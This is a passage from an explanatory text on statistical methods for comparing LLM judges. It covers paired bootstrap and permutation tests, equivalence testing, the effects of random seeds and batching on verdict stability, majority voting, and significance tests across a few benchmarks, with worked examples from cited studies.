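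If the interval excludes zero, the gain is significant at the 5% level. The procedure works for Spearman's coefficient, Kendall's tau or any other measure. It doesn't assume normal data, but the interval may be too narrow when there are few sessions. Drawing separate samples for the two judges would lose the benefit of pairing. The improvement is the right quantity to test, and *Through the Judge's Eyes* (2025) used one-sided bootstrap tests to check whether fine-tuned judges had improved in Kendall's tau.

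A permutation test instead imitates a world in which it doesn't matter which judge gave which score:

1. Put both judges' scores on the same scale, for instance by converting them to ranks.
2. For each session, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the two judges' scores.
3. Compute the gain again from the shuffled scores.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times. The p-value is the share of shuffled gains at least as far from zero as the real one.

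Strictly, this tests whether the two judges' scores are interchangeable, a stronger condition than equal correlations. Two judges could correlate equally well with human ratings even if one gives decimal scores and the other gives tied scores to half the sessions. Shuffling scores between them would then create a mix that neither judge would produce.

Both methods need a decision about what counts as one unit. If several of the sessions came from the same user, the team should draw or swap whole users. The decision is more complicated when several systems have all answered the same inputs, because the scores then form a grid with a row for each system and a column for each input. Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2021), in *A Statistical Analysis of Summarization Evaluation Metrics Using Resampling Methods*, set out three options:

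| Resample | Bootstrap | Permutation test | The result should hold for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems | Draw whole rows | Swap the judges' scores for a whole row | New systems, same inputs |
| Inputs | Draw whole columns | Swap the judges' scores for a whole column | Same systems, new inputs |
| Both | Draw rows and columns, and use the cells where they cross | Swap the judges' scores in each cell separately | New systems and new inputs |

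In the disagreement over the story judges, resampling stories would test whether Beluga-13B's lead holds for the same ten or so systems, and resampling systems would test whether it holds for others. The invented team has only one chatbot, so it can resample sessions but can't test a claim about other chatbots.

### Which interval holds up on new data

Deutsch and colleagues compared these options on three collections of human-rated summaries. They split the systems and the inputs of each collection in half at random and computed a 95% interval for a metric's correlation with human ratings from one half. Then they checked whether the correlation in the other half fell inside, and repeated this 1,000 times. For correlations across whole systems, it did so in these shares of the trials:

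| Method | TAC'08: 58 systems, 48 inputs | SummEval: 16 systems, 100 inputs | Third collection: 25 systems, 100 inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher's formula | 72% | 87% | 85% |
| Bootstrap, systems | 76% | 81% | 80% |
| Bootstrap, inputs | 58% | 70% | 68% |
| Bootstrap, both | 82% | 98% | 94% |

Deutsch and colleagues take 95% as the target and conclude that resampling both is best. This target is debatable because the correlation in the other half has its own sampling error. A correct 95% interval for the true correlation should therefore contain the other half's correlation only about 83% of the time. By that standard, resampling only systems does fairly well here, and resampling both gives intervals that are too wide in two of the three collections.

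Either way, resampling only inputs gives intervals that are too narrow for anyone who wants to use the metric on new systems. Developers often use a metric this way, to evaluate systems that didn't exist when it was validated. The low figures also show that the choice of systems contributed more uncertainty than the choice of inputs.

The results were similar when Deutsch and colleagues computed a correlation for each input and averaged them. The interval contained the other half's correlation in 62% to 73% of trials when they resampled only inputs or only systems, and in 88% to 93% when they resampled both. Fisher's formula, which isn't designed for an average of correlations, reached 100% because its intervals were too wide to be useful.

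### Which test detects a real gain

Measuring a test's power requires two metrics, one known to be better than the other. Deutsch and colleagues used ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words, and a worse version of it computed on only a random part of each summary. They then counted how often each test showed the full version to be significantly better on SummEval.

The permutation test with swaps in every cell had the most power, regardless of which part of the summary the worse version used. The Williams test almost never detected the difference. The bootstrap that resampled both systems and inputs had almost no power for correlations across systems, and less power than the permutation test for averages over inputs.

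The Williams test often finds differences between metrics in machine translation, and Deutsch and colleagues attribute its failure in summarisation to the lower correlations there. In one translation dataset from 2019, where metrics correlated with human ratings at about 0.9, the test found 81 significant differences among 231 pairs of metrics. After they shifted the correlations down to an average of 0.6, the test found only 3. García‐Pérez's simulations confirm that power falls as the two correlations approach zero.

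The number of systems must also matter. With SummEval's 16 systems, two metrics that correlate with human ratings at 0.6 and 0.5, and with each other at 0.9, give a t-value of only 1.0. The software library nlpstats, which includes the test, sets n to the number of systems even when the correlation is an average over many inputs. If the simulation did the same, the test treated an average over 100 articles as if it came from a single article. The simulation's result is therefore not a reason to avoid the Williams test for several hundred independent sessions.

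High power is an advantage only if the test doesn't also give too many false positives, and this simulation measured only power. Swapping cell by cell may give too many false positives when the claim is about new systems. Each system's average covers 100 articles, so when about half of them swap scores, both shuffled metrics end up with nearly the same average for that system, and their correlations with the human ratings are almost equal too. Even a modest real gain looks exceptional next to these tiny shuffled gains. The p-value would then mostly reflect the choice of articles, although the choice of systems mattered more in the interval experiment. Swapping whole systems is safer here, even though it will find fewer significant gains.

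### What this meant for summarisation metrics

The intervals for real metrics were very wide. ROUGE-2, which counts shared pairs of neighbouring words, had a Kendall correlation with human rankings of systems between 0.49 and 0.74 on TAC'08, and between −0.09 and 0.84 on SummEval. The second interval means ROUGE-2 might put from 9% to 54% of system pairs in the wrong order. Deutsch and colleagues think the extremes are unlikely, but they advise researchers to rely less on such metrics.

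Almost all the metrics' intervals overlapped, but the cell-by-cell permutation test still found some significant differences. For ranking systems on TAC'08 and SummEval, two newer metrics, QAEval and BERTScore, beat several others. QAEval checks whether a summary answers questions about the content, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare the meanings of words. The test found no significant difference between these two. BERTScore was also significantly better than every other metric at ranking summaries of the same document. No other metric consistently beat all versions of ROUGE, although several had been introduced as improvements on it.

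On the third collection, by contrast, ROUGE did well. The collection used the same kind of news articles as SummEval, but its creators chose summaries to cover a range of metric scores, whereas SummEval's were selected at random. Deutsch and colleagues suspect that the wider range made the summaries easier to rank. A significant gain on one collection may therefore depend on how its items were selected.

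### Why a non-significant difference does not show equality

Researchers sometimes hope to find no difference, for example when they want to replace human raters with a cheaper judge. In *Rethinking Evaluation in Retrieval-Augmented Personalized Dialogue*, Zhang and Traum (2026) had two people and two language models, ChatGPT-o1 and DeepSeek-R1, rate chatbot replies in 20 situations. They used the Williams test to compare how well the raters agreed with each other, and reported no significant differences among the correlations between people and models, "confirming that their evaluations are statistically indistinguishable".

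One of the comparisons in their own appendix was significant. The second person's ratings correlated at 0.555 with the first person's but at only 0.309 with DeepSeek's (p = 0.035). The other comparisons of this kind were not significant, but the estimates are too imprecise to show that people agree with models as well as they agree with each other. For example, the first person's ratings correlated at 0.555 with the second person's and at 0.487 with ChatGPT-o1's (p = 0.51). The reported t-value implies a 95% interval for the difference of about −0.14 to 0.27, so ChatGPT-o1 could agree with the first person slightly better than the second person does, or much worse. Even this interval is probably too narrow, because the 40 items came from only 20 situations.

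Showing that two judges are equally good requires an equivalence test. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual procedure. The researcher first decides on the largest difference that would be too small to matter, and must do so before seeing the results. Suppose that the invented team sets this margin at 0.05. It then runs two one-sided tests:

1. Can it reject the hypothesis that the new judge is worse by 0.05 or more?
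2. Can it reject the hypothesis that the new judge is better by 0.05 or more?

If two one-sided tests reject both a gain of −0.05 or lower and a gain of 0.05 or higher, each at the 5% level, the judges are equivalent within that margin. This is the same as checking whether the 90% confidence interval for the gain lies between −0.05 and 0.05. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test allows a 5% error in one direction.

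The team's 90% interval runs from about −0.02 to 0.16, so the team has shown neither that the judges are equivalent nor that they differ. *An Initial Genetic Correlation Analysis of Externalizing Behavior and Neuroimaging Phenotypes* calls such results "inconclusive", a better label than "no difference". In Zhang and Traum's comparison of ChatGPT-o1 with the second person, the 90% interval runs from about −0.10 to 0.24, so the result would be inconclusive even with a generous equivalence margin of 0.20.

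Showing that two judges are equivalent usually takes more data than showing that they differ. If the invented team's two judges were equally good, the team would need about 1,000 sessions for an 80% chance of showing that their correlations differ by less than 0.05. With very large samples, a gain can be statistically significant but negligible. On 10,000 sessions, a gain of 0.02 would have a t-value of about 3.7, yet its 90% interval would run from 0.01 to 0.03, well inside the 0.05 margin.

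A team that only wants to replace an expensive judge with a cheap one needs just the first of the two tests, since it wouldn't mind if the cheap one were better. A team that wants to justify the cost of switching can test whether the gain is larger than some minimum, such as 0.05, instead of larger than zero. The package by Diedenhofen and Musch can run this test by checking whether a confidence interval for the gain excludes that minimum.

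## What fixing a random seed does and does not control

The Williams test and the bootstrap take each judge's scores as given. If the invented team ran both judges again on the same 100 sessions, some scores would probably change, and the gain would no longer be exactly 0.07. Some papers fix a seed for this reason, and others average over several seeds. Both are good habits, but neither shows whether the gain would hold on new sessions.

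### What a seed governs

A study of judges can use random numbers in several places, and some of its variation doesn't come from random numbers at all:

| Source of variation | Where it arises | Does fixing a seed control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights and order of the training data | Trained judges, such as MTDEval | Yes, on the same machine and software |
| Choice of words in the verdict | Prompted judges | Yes, if the service accepts a seed |
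| Division of the data into training and test items | Trained judges | Yes |
| Order in which the judge sees two answers | Pairwise judges | Yes |
| Grouping of requests, routing and hardware | Judges on a remote service | No |

A prompted judge writes its verdict one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model gives every possible token a probability, and a setting called *temperature* controls how the program picks one. At temperature 1, the program draws a token at random according to these probabilities. At temperature 0, it always takes the most probable token, so the seed has no effect. Even then, the same session often gets different scores when it is judged more than once.

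One reason is rounding. A remote service processes many customers' requests together in batches, and the batch size can change the order in which the hardware adds numbers. If a computer kept only three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 + 4 added from left to right would give 1,000, because rounding removes each 4, but adding the two 4s first would give 1,010. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, such an error can change which one the program picks, and the rest of the verdict then continues from a different token.

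Some models also send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks, and this routing can depend on the other requests in the batch. The service may run a repeated request on a different type of chip. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) names batching, routing and hardware as likely causes of unstable verdicts but doesn't test them.

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did test batching in *Phantom Gains*, although their model was solving maths problems instead of judging. It answered the same 200 problems twice at temperature 0. When they sent 64 requests at a time, 16 answers changed between right and wrong, compared with 4 when they sent one request at a time (p = 0.005). Batching therefore seems to cause most of the changes. The remaining 4 changes (2% of answers) could come from other customers' requests, which the team couldn't control.

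### One seed or several

Fixing a random seed lets other people rerun the code, get the same numbers and look for mistakes. But the result still reflects whatever luck came with that seed. To find out how much the result depends on luck, researchers have to run the code with different seeds and see how much the results vary.

Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism*, compared runs that shared a seed with runs that used different seeds. They tested a diffusion language model, which starts from a fully masked text and fills in the blanks over many steps. The test sets were PIQA, which has questions about everyday physical situations, and HumanEval, which has programming problems. Ten runs with the same seed gave identical outputs on both. Ten runs with different seeds still gave the same programs on HumanEval, but any two of them disagreed on an average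 of 12% of the PIQA questions.

The settings probably explain the difference, because a seed affects only the steps that use random numbers. For the programs, the model always took the most probable token and filled in the blanks it was most confident about first, so it made no random choices. For PIQA, it estimated each answer's probability from 128 random samples.

If Fang and colleagues had repeated only the first kind of launch, they would have correctly reported a standard deviation of exactly zero for PIQA, but that figure would not have been useful. Most of the variation was also not visible in the overall accuracy, which had a standard deviation across seeds of only 0.8 percentage points. Similarly, a judge's correlation with human ratings can stay almost constant while many of the judge's scores change.

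At temperature 0, changing the seed may be no different from simply repeating the run. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners*, Akarajaradwong, Lertprasertphakorn and colleagues (2026) had three LLM judges score 15 answers to a Thai bar exam at temperature 0 with seeds 44, 45 and 46. The judges scored each answer from 0 to 10 in half points.

| Judge | Krippendorff's alpha across the three seeds | Average standard deviation per answer |
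|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 0.998 | 0.00 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.945 | 0.25 points |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 0.877 | 0.39 points |

If the services applied the temperature setting, the seeds had no effect, and the differences came from batching, routing or hardware. Fifteen answers are too few to rank the three judges by stability. But changing the judge mattered more than repeating the run, since alpha between the three judges was only 0.77.

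### How often verdicts change

Ayyagari ran a much larger test, with four judges on Google's cloud platform at temperature 0. Each judge compared answers from ten models with a fixed reference answer, making 5,000 comparisons on Arena-Hard and 8,050 on AlpacaEval 2. Ayyagari repeated every comparison ten times. The flip rate is the probability that two runs give different verdicts on the same comparison.

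| Judge | Flip rate, Arena-Hard | Flip rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.13% | 0.24% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.57% | not completed |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.94% | 5.29% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5.16% | 9.71% |

Gemini gave the same verdict in all ten runs on 87.5% of the Arena-Hard comparisons. On the remaining 12.5%, two runs disagreed about 40% of the time.

All these rates may be too low, because the platform may sometimes have returned a stored verdict instead of computing a new one, and Ayyagari didn't prevent this. If it happened more often for Haiku, it could explain some of Haiku's stability. A stable judge also isn't necessarily a good one. In the Thai study, Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, which may be easy to repeat but leaves many answers tied.

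With Gemini, the main judge in the study, the best model, the top three and the top five were the same in all ten runs. Only nearly tied models changed order. On AlpacaEval 2, Llama-4-Maverick (39.6% of comparisons won) and Llama-3.3-70B (39.3%) swapped places in four of the ten runs.

This roughly matches what the flip rate predicts. When a verdict is either a win or a loss, its variance between runs is half the flip rate, or about 0.026 here. Over 805 prompts, one model's win rate therefore has a standard deviation of √(0.026/805), or about 0.6 percentage points, and the difference between two models' win rates has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. A lead of 0.3 points would then reverse in about 36% of runs.

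Averages over hundreds of items therefore hide most of this noise, but a less stable judge can still change the order of a leaderboard from run to run. With Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, two runs on Arena-Hard put different models in the top three more than half the time.

### Majority votes

Repeating a comparison and taking the majority verdict removes some of the noise. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) estimated how many repetitions this takes. Two small OpenAI models each judged 29 pairs of answers 50 times at temperature 1, with the two answers in random order. On average, 13.6% of the verdicts on a question differed from the majority verdict.

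Yagubyan also calls this a flip rate, but it isn't the same measure as Ayyagari's. If ties are rare, a 13.6% minority means two runs disagree 14% to 24% of the time, depending on how the disagreement is spread across the questions. The higher temperature probably explains part of the gap between the two studies. Yagubyan also chose pairs of answers that were close in quality, and some verdicts may have changed because of the order of the answers.

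According to Yagubyan, a majority vote needs 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50. For the most unstable questions it needs 15. The average depends heavily on how many questions are close:

| Share of verdicts in the minority | Runs needed for a 95% chance of the usual verdict |
|---|---|
| 13.6% | about 3 |
| 30% | 15 |
| 40% | about 65 |

These figures assume two possible verdicts and independent runs. They are higher than Yagubyan's for very close questions, partly because Yagubyan drew the small votes from the same 50 runs that defined the correct result. Most questions need far fewer than 11 runs and a few need far more, so starting with three and adding runs only where they disagree is better than running every comparison 11 times.

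A majority vote recovers the verdict that the judge usually gives, which may still be wrong. That verdict also depends on the prompt's wording. When Yagubyan reworded the instructions without changing their meaning, the majority verdict changed in 25% of the cases tested, which repeating a single prompt would not have revealed.

### Where the uncertainty in a gain comes from

Neither Ayyagari nor Yagubyan compared verdicts with human ratings, so their flip rates don't directly give the uncertainty of a gain in correlation. For that, a team has to separate the luck in its sessions from the luck in its runs. Suppose that it scores n sessions S times with each judge, computes the gain in each run and averages the S gains. The variance of this average is approximately

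V(session)/n + V(seed)/S + V(interaction)/(nS)

- V(session) measures how much the gain depends on which sessions the team happened to draw. Only more sessions reduce this part.
- V(seed) measures changes that affect a judge's quality on all sessions, for example when one training run produces a worse judge than another. Only more runs reduce this part.
- V(interaction) measures changes that affect single sessions, for example when a judge gives session 12 a 4 in one run and a 3 in the next. Either more sessions or more runs reduce this part.

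The formula is exact for a balanced experiment that measures an average. It is approximate for a correlation, which behaves much like an average when there are many sessions.

The relative size of the last two parts depends on the kind of judge. A prompted judge scores each session in a separate request, so random variation in its output for one session doesn't affect the others. V(seed) should therefore be close to zero, and the noise between runs shrinks as the number of sessions grows. A trained judge scores every session with the same network, so a bad training run can affect all the scores. Scoring 10,000 sessions would measure that network's performance precisely, but it wouldn't average out the effect of the training run.

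Ayyagari's data show how the session part and the run part can compare in practice, although they concern the models that a judge ranks instead of the judge itself. Ranking ten models produces nine pairs of neighbours. Ayyagari counted the pairs for which a bootstrap gave less than 95% confidence that the higher model was really ahead. The first count allowed only for the choice of prompts, the second only for differences between runs, and the third for both:

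| Judge, on Arena-Hard | Prompts only | Runs only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 9 | 3 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 7 of 9 |

Run noise alone would make the order of three or four pairs uncertain, but the choice of prompts already made nearly all of these uncertain. Even with a perfectly repeatable judge, almost as much of the ranking would have been undecided.

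### The t-test over seeds

Suppose the invented team runs each judge with five seeds on its 100 sessions. The new judge averages 0.52 and the baseline 0.45, each with a standard deviation of 0.01 across seeds. The paper reports 0.52 ± 0.01 against 0.45 ± 0.01, which looks decisive. A t-test on the ten correlations seems to confirm it:

t = 0.07 / √(0.01²/5 + 0.01²/5) = 0.07 / 0.0063 ≈ 11

The t-test's p-value is below 0.00001, while the Williams test on the 100 sessions gave 0.20. Both calculations are correct. The t-test shows that the new judge would almost certainly beat the baseline again if the team reran both judges on the same 100 sessions. The Williams test assesses whether it would beat the baseline on other sessions.

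Using the first result as evidence for the second claim is a mistake. All ten correlations come from the same 100 sessions. If these sessions happen to suit the new judge, they raise its correlation with every seed, so the spread across seeds can't show the effect.

The variance formula combines both kinds of luck. The session part for 100 sessions is 0.055², or about 0.0030. The run part for one seed per judge is 0.01² + 0.01² = 0.0002. If we treat all of this as V(seed), as for a trained judge, we get:

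| Sessions | Seeds per judge | t over seeds | Standard error from both sources | Gain divided by this standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | none | 0.057 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 5 | 11 | 0.055 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 35 | 0.055 | 1.3 |
| 400 | 5 | 11 | 0.028 | 2.5 |

Increasing the number of seeds from 5 to 50 triples the t-value over seeds but leaves the real uncertainty practically unchanged, because no number of seeds can reduce the part of the variance that comes from sessions. Increasing the number of sessions from 100 to 400 halves the real uncertainty.

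Seeds matter more when a judge is less stable. If each judge's correlation had a standard deviation of 0.04 across seeds, the choice of seed would add about as much uncertainty as the choice of 100 sessions. A Williams test on one run would then overstate the evidence for a claim about retrained judges.

### Jury-on-Demand's ten runs

Sometimes the seed also changes the test items, which makes the ± harder to interpret. *Who Judges the Judge?* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Jury-on-Demand, which combines ten language-model judges. For each judge, a small classifier learns to predict whether the judge's score will be close to the human one, using features such as the text's length, readability and topic. For each new text, the system picks the judges predicted to be most reliable and averages their scores, giving more weight to the more reliable ones. The main baselines are static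 juries, which combine the same pool of judges in the same way for every text.

Li and colleagues ran the experiment ten times. The seed determined how they split the data into 60% for training, 20% for tuning and 20% for testing. The table gives the average Kendall correlation with the reference scores and its standard deviation over the ten runs. Half the tasks involve summaries and half involve retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using documents it has looked up.

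| Task | Jury-on-Demand | Best static jury | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, completeness | 0.48 ± 0.03 | 0.47 ± 0.02 | +0.01 |
| Summaries, groundedness | 0.54 ± 0.04 | 0.56 ± 0.02 | −0.02 |
| Summaries, relevance | 0.64 ± 0.02 | 0.64 ± 0.01 | 0.00 |
| RAG, completeness | 0.50 ± 0.03 | 0.38 ± 0.03 | +0.12 |
| RAG, groundedness | 0.68 ± 0.02 | 0.65 ± 0.02 | +0.03 |
| RAG, relevance | 0.61 ± 0.01 | 0.59 ± 0.01 | +0.02 |

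Li and colleagues claim that their method has the highest average in all six categories, but in their own table all four static juries did better on the groundedness of summaries. The method's advantage is also much clearer for RAG than for summaries. The largest gain is on RAG completeness, where they created the reference scores by deleting sentences from good answers and giving the shortened answers lower scores, rather than by using human ratings.

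The ± shows how much the result varies with the random split, which determines which items train the classifiers and which test the system. A single language model needs no training here, so its ± reflects only the choice of test items. The ± doesn't include variation from having the ten models score everything again, since the paper describes no repeated scoring, or from using other raters or datasets.

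Unlike the five seeds in the running example, these runs reflect some of the luck in drawing items, but they understate it because all the test sets come from the same pool. For a judge that needs no training, let v be the variance of its correlation on a completely new test set of the same size. Each test set contains a fifth of the pool, so the variance between splits is about 0.8v, and averaging ten splits reduces this to 0.08v. The pool is itself a sample, five times as large as one test set, which adds 0.2v however many splits the researchers make. The total is 0.28v, but a calculation that treats the ten runs as independent gives 0.08v, so its standard error is only about half as large as it should be.

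This affects the paper's significance tests. Li and colleagues used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the ten differences between two methods by size and checks whether the positive ones outweigh the negative ones. If one method scores higher in all ten runs, the one-sided p-value is 1/1024, or about 0.001, however small the differences are. For example, Jury-on-Demand reached 0.46 on a set of review summaries, where the simple average of all ten judges reached 0.42. Their standard deviations were 0.06 and 0.04, but the p-value was 0.001 because Jury-on-Demand was ahead on every split. This is good evidence that Jury-on-Demand does better on that pool of summaries, but weaker evidence that it would do better on new ones.

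For the groundedness of summaries, the one-sided p-values against the four static juries were between 0.958 and 0.997. If we reverse the direction of the test, three of the four juries beat Jury-on-Demand at p < 0.03. Because the splits overlap, neither this result nor those in Jury-on-Demand's favor should be taken at face value. The gain of 0.12 on RAG completeness is large enough to remain significant after the correction, but the smaller gains need a confidence interval computed by resampling the items.

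### When a single training run misleads

Xu and colleagues show how wrong a single seed can be when a method involves training. They trained Qwen3-8B on its own solutions to maths problems in two ways. One method, STaR, kept the solutions that reached the correct answer. The other kept the solutions that agreed with the model's most common answer. Xu and colleagues then counted how many problems the model could no longer solve for each problem it had newly learned to solve, so a lower number is better:

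| | First seed | Second seed | Third seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 0.70 | 0.74 | 0.45 |
| Majority vote | 0.55 | 1.53 | 1.33 |

With the first seed alone, majority vote looks less harmful than STaR, but the other two seeds reverse the order. Majority vote's effect on accuracy also varied by seed, with a gain of 4.0 points for one and losses of 2.8 and 1.0 for the others. STaR gained at least 5.6 points with every seed.

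The reversal is less dramatic than it sounds, because the first seed's lead wasn't significant (p = 0.41). Three seeds also don't establish that STaR is better on this measure. Majority vote varied so much between them that a t-test across the seeds gives a p-value of about 0.2. Xu and colleagues got p = 0.0076 by pooling the problems from the two later seeds, but they rightly refuse to rely on it. Pooling treats each problem as independent evidence about the method, although all the problems in one run depend on the same training.

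A trained judge carries the same risk. MTDEval's reported correlations could come from a typical training run or from an unusually good or bad one. Training a small network on fixed inputs, as MTDEval does, may well be more stable than training Qwen3-8B, but only repeated training would show this.

### Choosing the best seed

A team that tries several seeds may be tempted to report only the best result. If results are normally distributed across seeds, the best of five will be on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten 1.54. Suppose the team reports the best of ten runs for the new judge and a single run for an equally good baseline. With a standard deviation of 0.01, the new judge will appear better by about 0.015 on average. With a standard deviation of 0.04, the false gain will be about 0.06, which is nearly the invented team's whole gain.

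Choosing a seed can be legitimate for a trained judge, because some training runs produce better networks and a developer can release the best one. But the developer has to choose it using validation data, then report its correlation on test data that played no part in the choice. The baseline should get the same number of attempts. The result then describes the released network, not the training method in general.

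Selecting the best-scoring seed has little benefit for a prompted judge. A seed that happened to produce good scores on these 100 sessions can't be expected to do the same on the next 100, because its random numbers will be applied to different texts.

### Sharing seeds between judges

Using the same seeds for both judges helps when the seed controls something they share. If both judges face the same random split, much of the random variation from the split cancels out of the gain, as it does when they score the same sessions. Suppose each judge's correlation with human ratings has a standard deviation of 0.02 across splits, and the two judges' values have a correlation of 0.8 across those splits. The gain then has a standard deviation of 0.013, compared with 0.028 if each judge got its own splits. Using the same seed for the order of the answers can also help if both judges tend to favour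 the first one.

But if the seed controls the starting weights of two different networks, or the words that two different models generate, sharing it does not make the runs a matched pair. Seed 44 gives both programs the same random numbers, but the programs use them for unrelated purposes. Pairing the two results for seed 44 in a t-test would then be arbitrary, and the team should treat the runs as two separate groups.

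### How many runs to report

Ayyagari recommends at least five runs for a judge, and Xu and colleagues recommend at least three training seeds. These are reasonable minimums for noticing a problem, but they measure its size poorly. If the results vary normally, a standard deviation estimated from a few runs has these 95% limits:

| Runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|
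| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 |

The true standard deviation could therefore be 0.06 even if the spread over three runs is 0.01. Xu and colleagues had a similar problem when they estimated how often an untrained model appears to gain new abilities by chance. With four evaluations, their estimate ranged from 0.022 to 0.098 depending on which four they used. They needed nine evaluations to keep the estimate within 0.02 of the value from all eleven.

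The invented team could start with five runs of each judge and compare the spread of the gain across runs with its standard error over sessions, 0.055. If the spread is much smaller, the money for more runs would be better spent on more human ratings. If the two are similar, or if the judge is trained and the winning judge changes between runs, the team should do ten or more runs of each. Ayyagari also advises turning off stored responses, because a service that returns the same saved verdict five times makes a judge look more stable than it is.

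The team also has to decide whether to average the correlations or the scores. The average of the five correlations describes a judge that users will run once. Averaging the five scores for each session before computing the correlation usually gives a higher result, but it describes a judge that users have to run five times. Either is fine if the team makes clear in the paper which one it used.

The team can capture both sources of random variation in one interval by extending the paired bootstrap so that each repetition also draws runs for each judge. For a prompted judge, the team can draw a run separately for each session, as Ayyagari did for each prompt. For a trained judge, it has to draw whole runs, because mixing scores from several trained networks would average out the differences between them. If the paper reports an average over five runs, each repetition should also average five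 runs drawn with replacement.

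## What a few benchmarks can and cannot show

The invented team's judge beat the baseline on all three benchmarks, with gains of 0.02, 0.07 and 0.12. The team wants to conclude that the judge will also beat the baseline on untested tasks. How strongly the results support this depends mainly on how many tasks the team has tried.

The standard tests for such claims treat each benchmark as a single observation, so the sample size is the number of benchmarks, whether each holds 50 items or 50,000. Demšar (2006), in *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets*, described these tests for classifiers, programs that sort items into categories. The same tests apply to judges if the gain in correlation replaces the gain in accuracy.

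### The sign test and the Wilcoxon test

The sign test only counts wins. If neither judge had an advantage across tasks, each benchmark would be like a coin toss. The new judge would win all k benchmarks with probability 1/2^k, and one judge or the other would do so with twice that probability. This is the smallest two-sided p-value the test can give:

smallest p = 2/2^k

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also uses the sizes of the gains. It ranks them from smallest to largest, ignoring their signs, and adds up the ranks of the losses. MTDEval's gains over Qwen3-8B were 0.002, −0.076 and 0.121, which have ranks 1, 2 and 3, so the only loss gives a sum of 2. If the signs were random, all eight combinations of plus and minus would be equally likely. Three of them give a sum of 2 or less (no loss, a loss at rank 1 only, or a loss at rank 2 only), so the two-sided p-value is 2 × 3/8 = 0.75.

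When a judge wins everywhere, the losing ranks add up to 0. Only one combination of signs produces this, so the Wilcoxon test has the same floor as the sign test:

| Benchmarks, all won | Smallest two-sided p |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0.0625 |
| 6 | 0.031 |
| 7 | 0.016 |
| 10 | 0.002 |

The team's three wins therefore give p = 0.25, and they would still give 0.25 if every gain were 0.30. To get p below 0.05 with no losses, the team needs at least six benchmarks. With one loss, the sign test needs nine, and the Wilcoxon test needs seven if the loss is smaller than all the gains.

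Even a good judge will often miss these minimums. A judge that beats the baseline on 80% of benchmarks would win on all of six randomly chosen ones only 26% of the time. The team would need about 20 benchmarks for an 80% chance of a significant sign test.

Demšar's table of critical values is labelled two-tailed and lists five wins out of five as significant at the 0.05 level, although the exact two-sided p-value is 0.0625. For small numbers of data sets, its entries are those of a one-sided test, which halves the smallest possible p-value. Five wins are enough if the team committed in advance to testing only whether its own judge is better.

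Demšar objects to counting only the wins that are significant on their own benchmark, as some researchers do, because this can miss real evidence. In his example, one algorithm beats another on 1,000 independent data sets, but never significantly. Chance could explain any single win but not plausibly all 1,000, yet the count of significant wins would be zero.

### The t-test and an assumption nobody can check

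The paired t-test has no such floor. It divides the average gain by its standard error:

t = average gain / (s/√k)

Here s is the standard deviation of the gains across benchmarks. The team's gains average 0.07 with s = 0.05, so t = 0.07/(0.05/√3) = 2.42. With k − 1 = 2 degrees of freedom, p is 0.14. If the gains had been 0.05, 0.07 and 0.09, the average would be the same, but s would be 0.02, t 6.06 and p 0.03.

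The t-test can give a p-value below 0.25 because it assumes that gains across tasks follow a normal distribution. Under this assumption, if three gains lie close together, the gains on other tasks are probably close to them too. But three values are too few to confirm that the distribution is normal. Beyond their average and spread, the only evidence about its shape is where the middle value lies between the outer two. In both sets of gains it lies exactly halfway, which could easily happen with a distribution that isn't normal. As Demšar points out, the t-test needs normality when the sample is small, but a small sample doesn't contain enough data to check it.

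The assumption fails if, for example, a judge gains about 0.07 on three-quarters of all tasks and loses 0.21 on the rest, so that its average gain is zero. Three randomly chosen benchmarks will all come from the favourable three-quarters 42% of the time. The gains will then be similar to each other, and the t-test may well show a significant advantage.

Outliers cause the opposite problem. If the team's third gain were 0.30 instead of 0.12, the average gain would rise to 0.13, but p would also rise, from 0.14 to 0.27, because the standard deviation grows faster than the average. Demšar also objects that an average only makes sense if the gains are comparable. This is doubtful for judges, because the size of a gain also depends on how reliable each benchmark's human ratings are.

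Demšar prefers the Wilcoxon test. He repeatedly drew ten data sets from a pool of 40 and compared pairs of learning algorithms on them. In almost all cases, the Wilcoxon test found significant differences more often than the t-test, and the sign test found the fewest. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) also recommends the Wilcoxon test for numerical scores, after simulations in which both it and the t-test controlled false positives in small samples. Those samples, however, consisted of items within a benchmark. Neither recommendation helps a team with three benchmarks, because a Wilcoxon test across only three benchmarks can't reach significance.

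### How seven dimensions become seven observations

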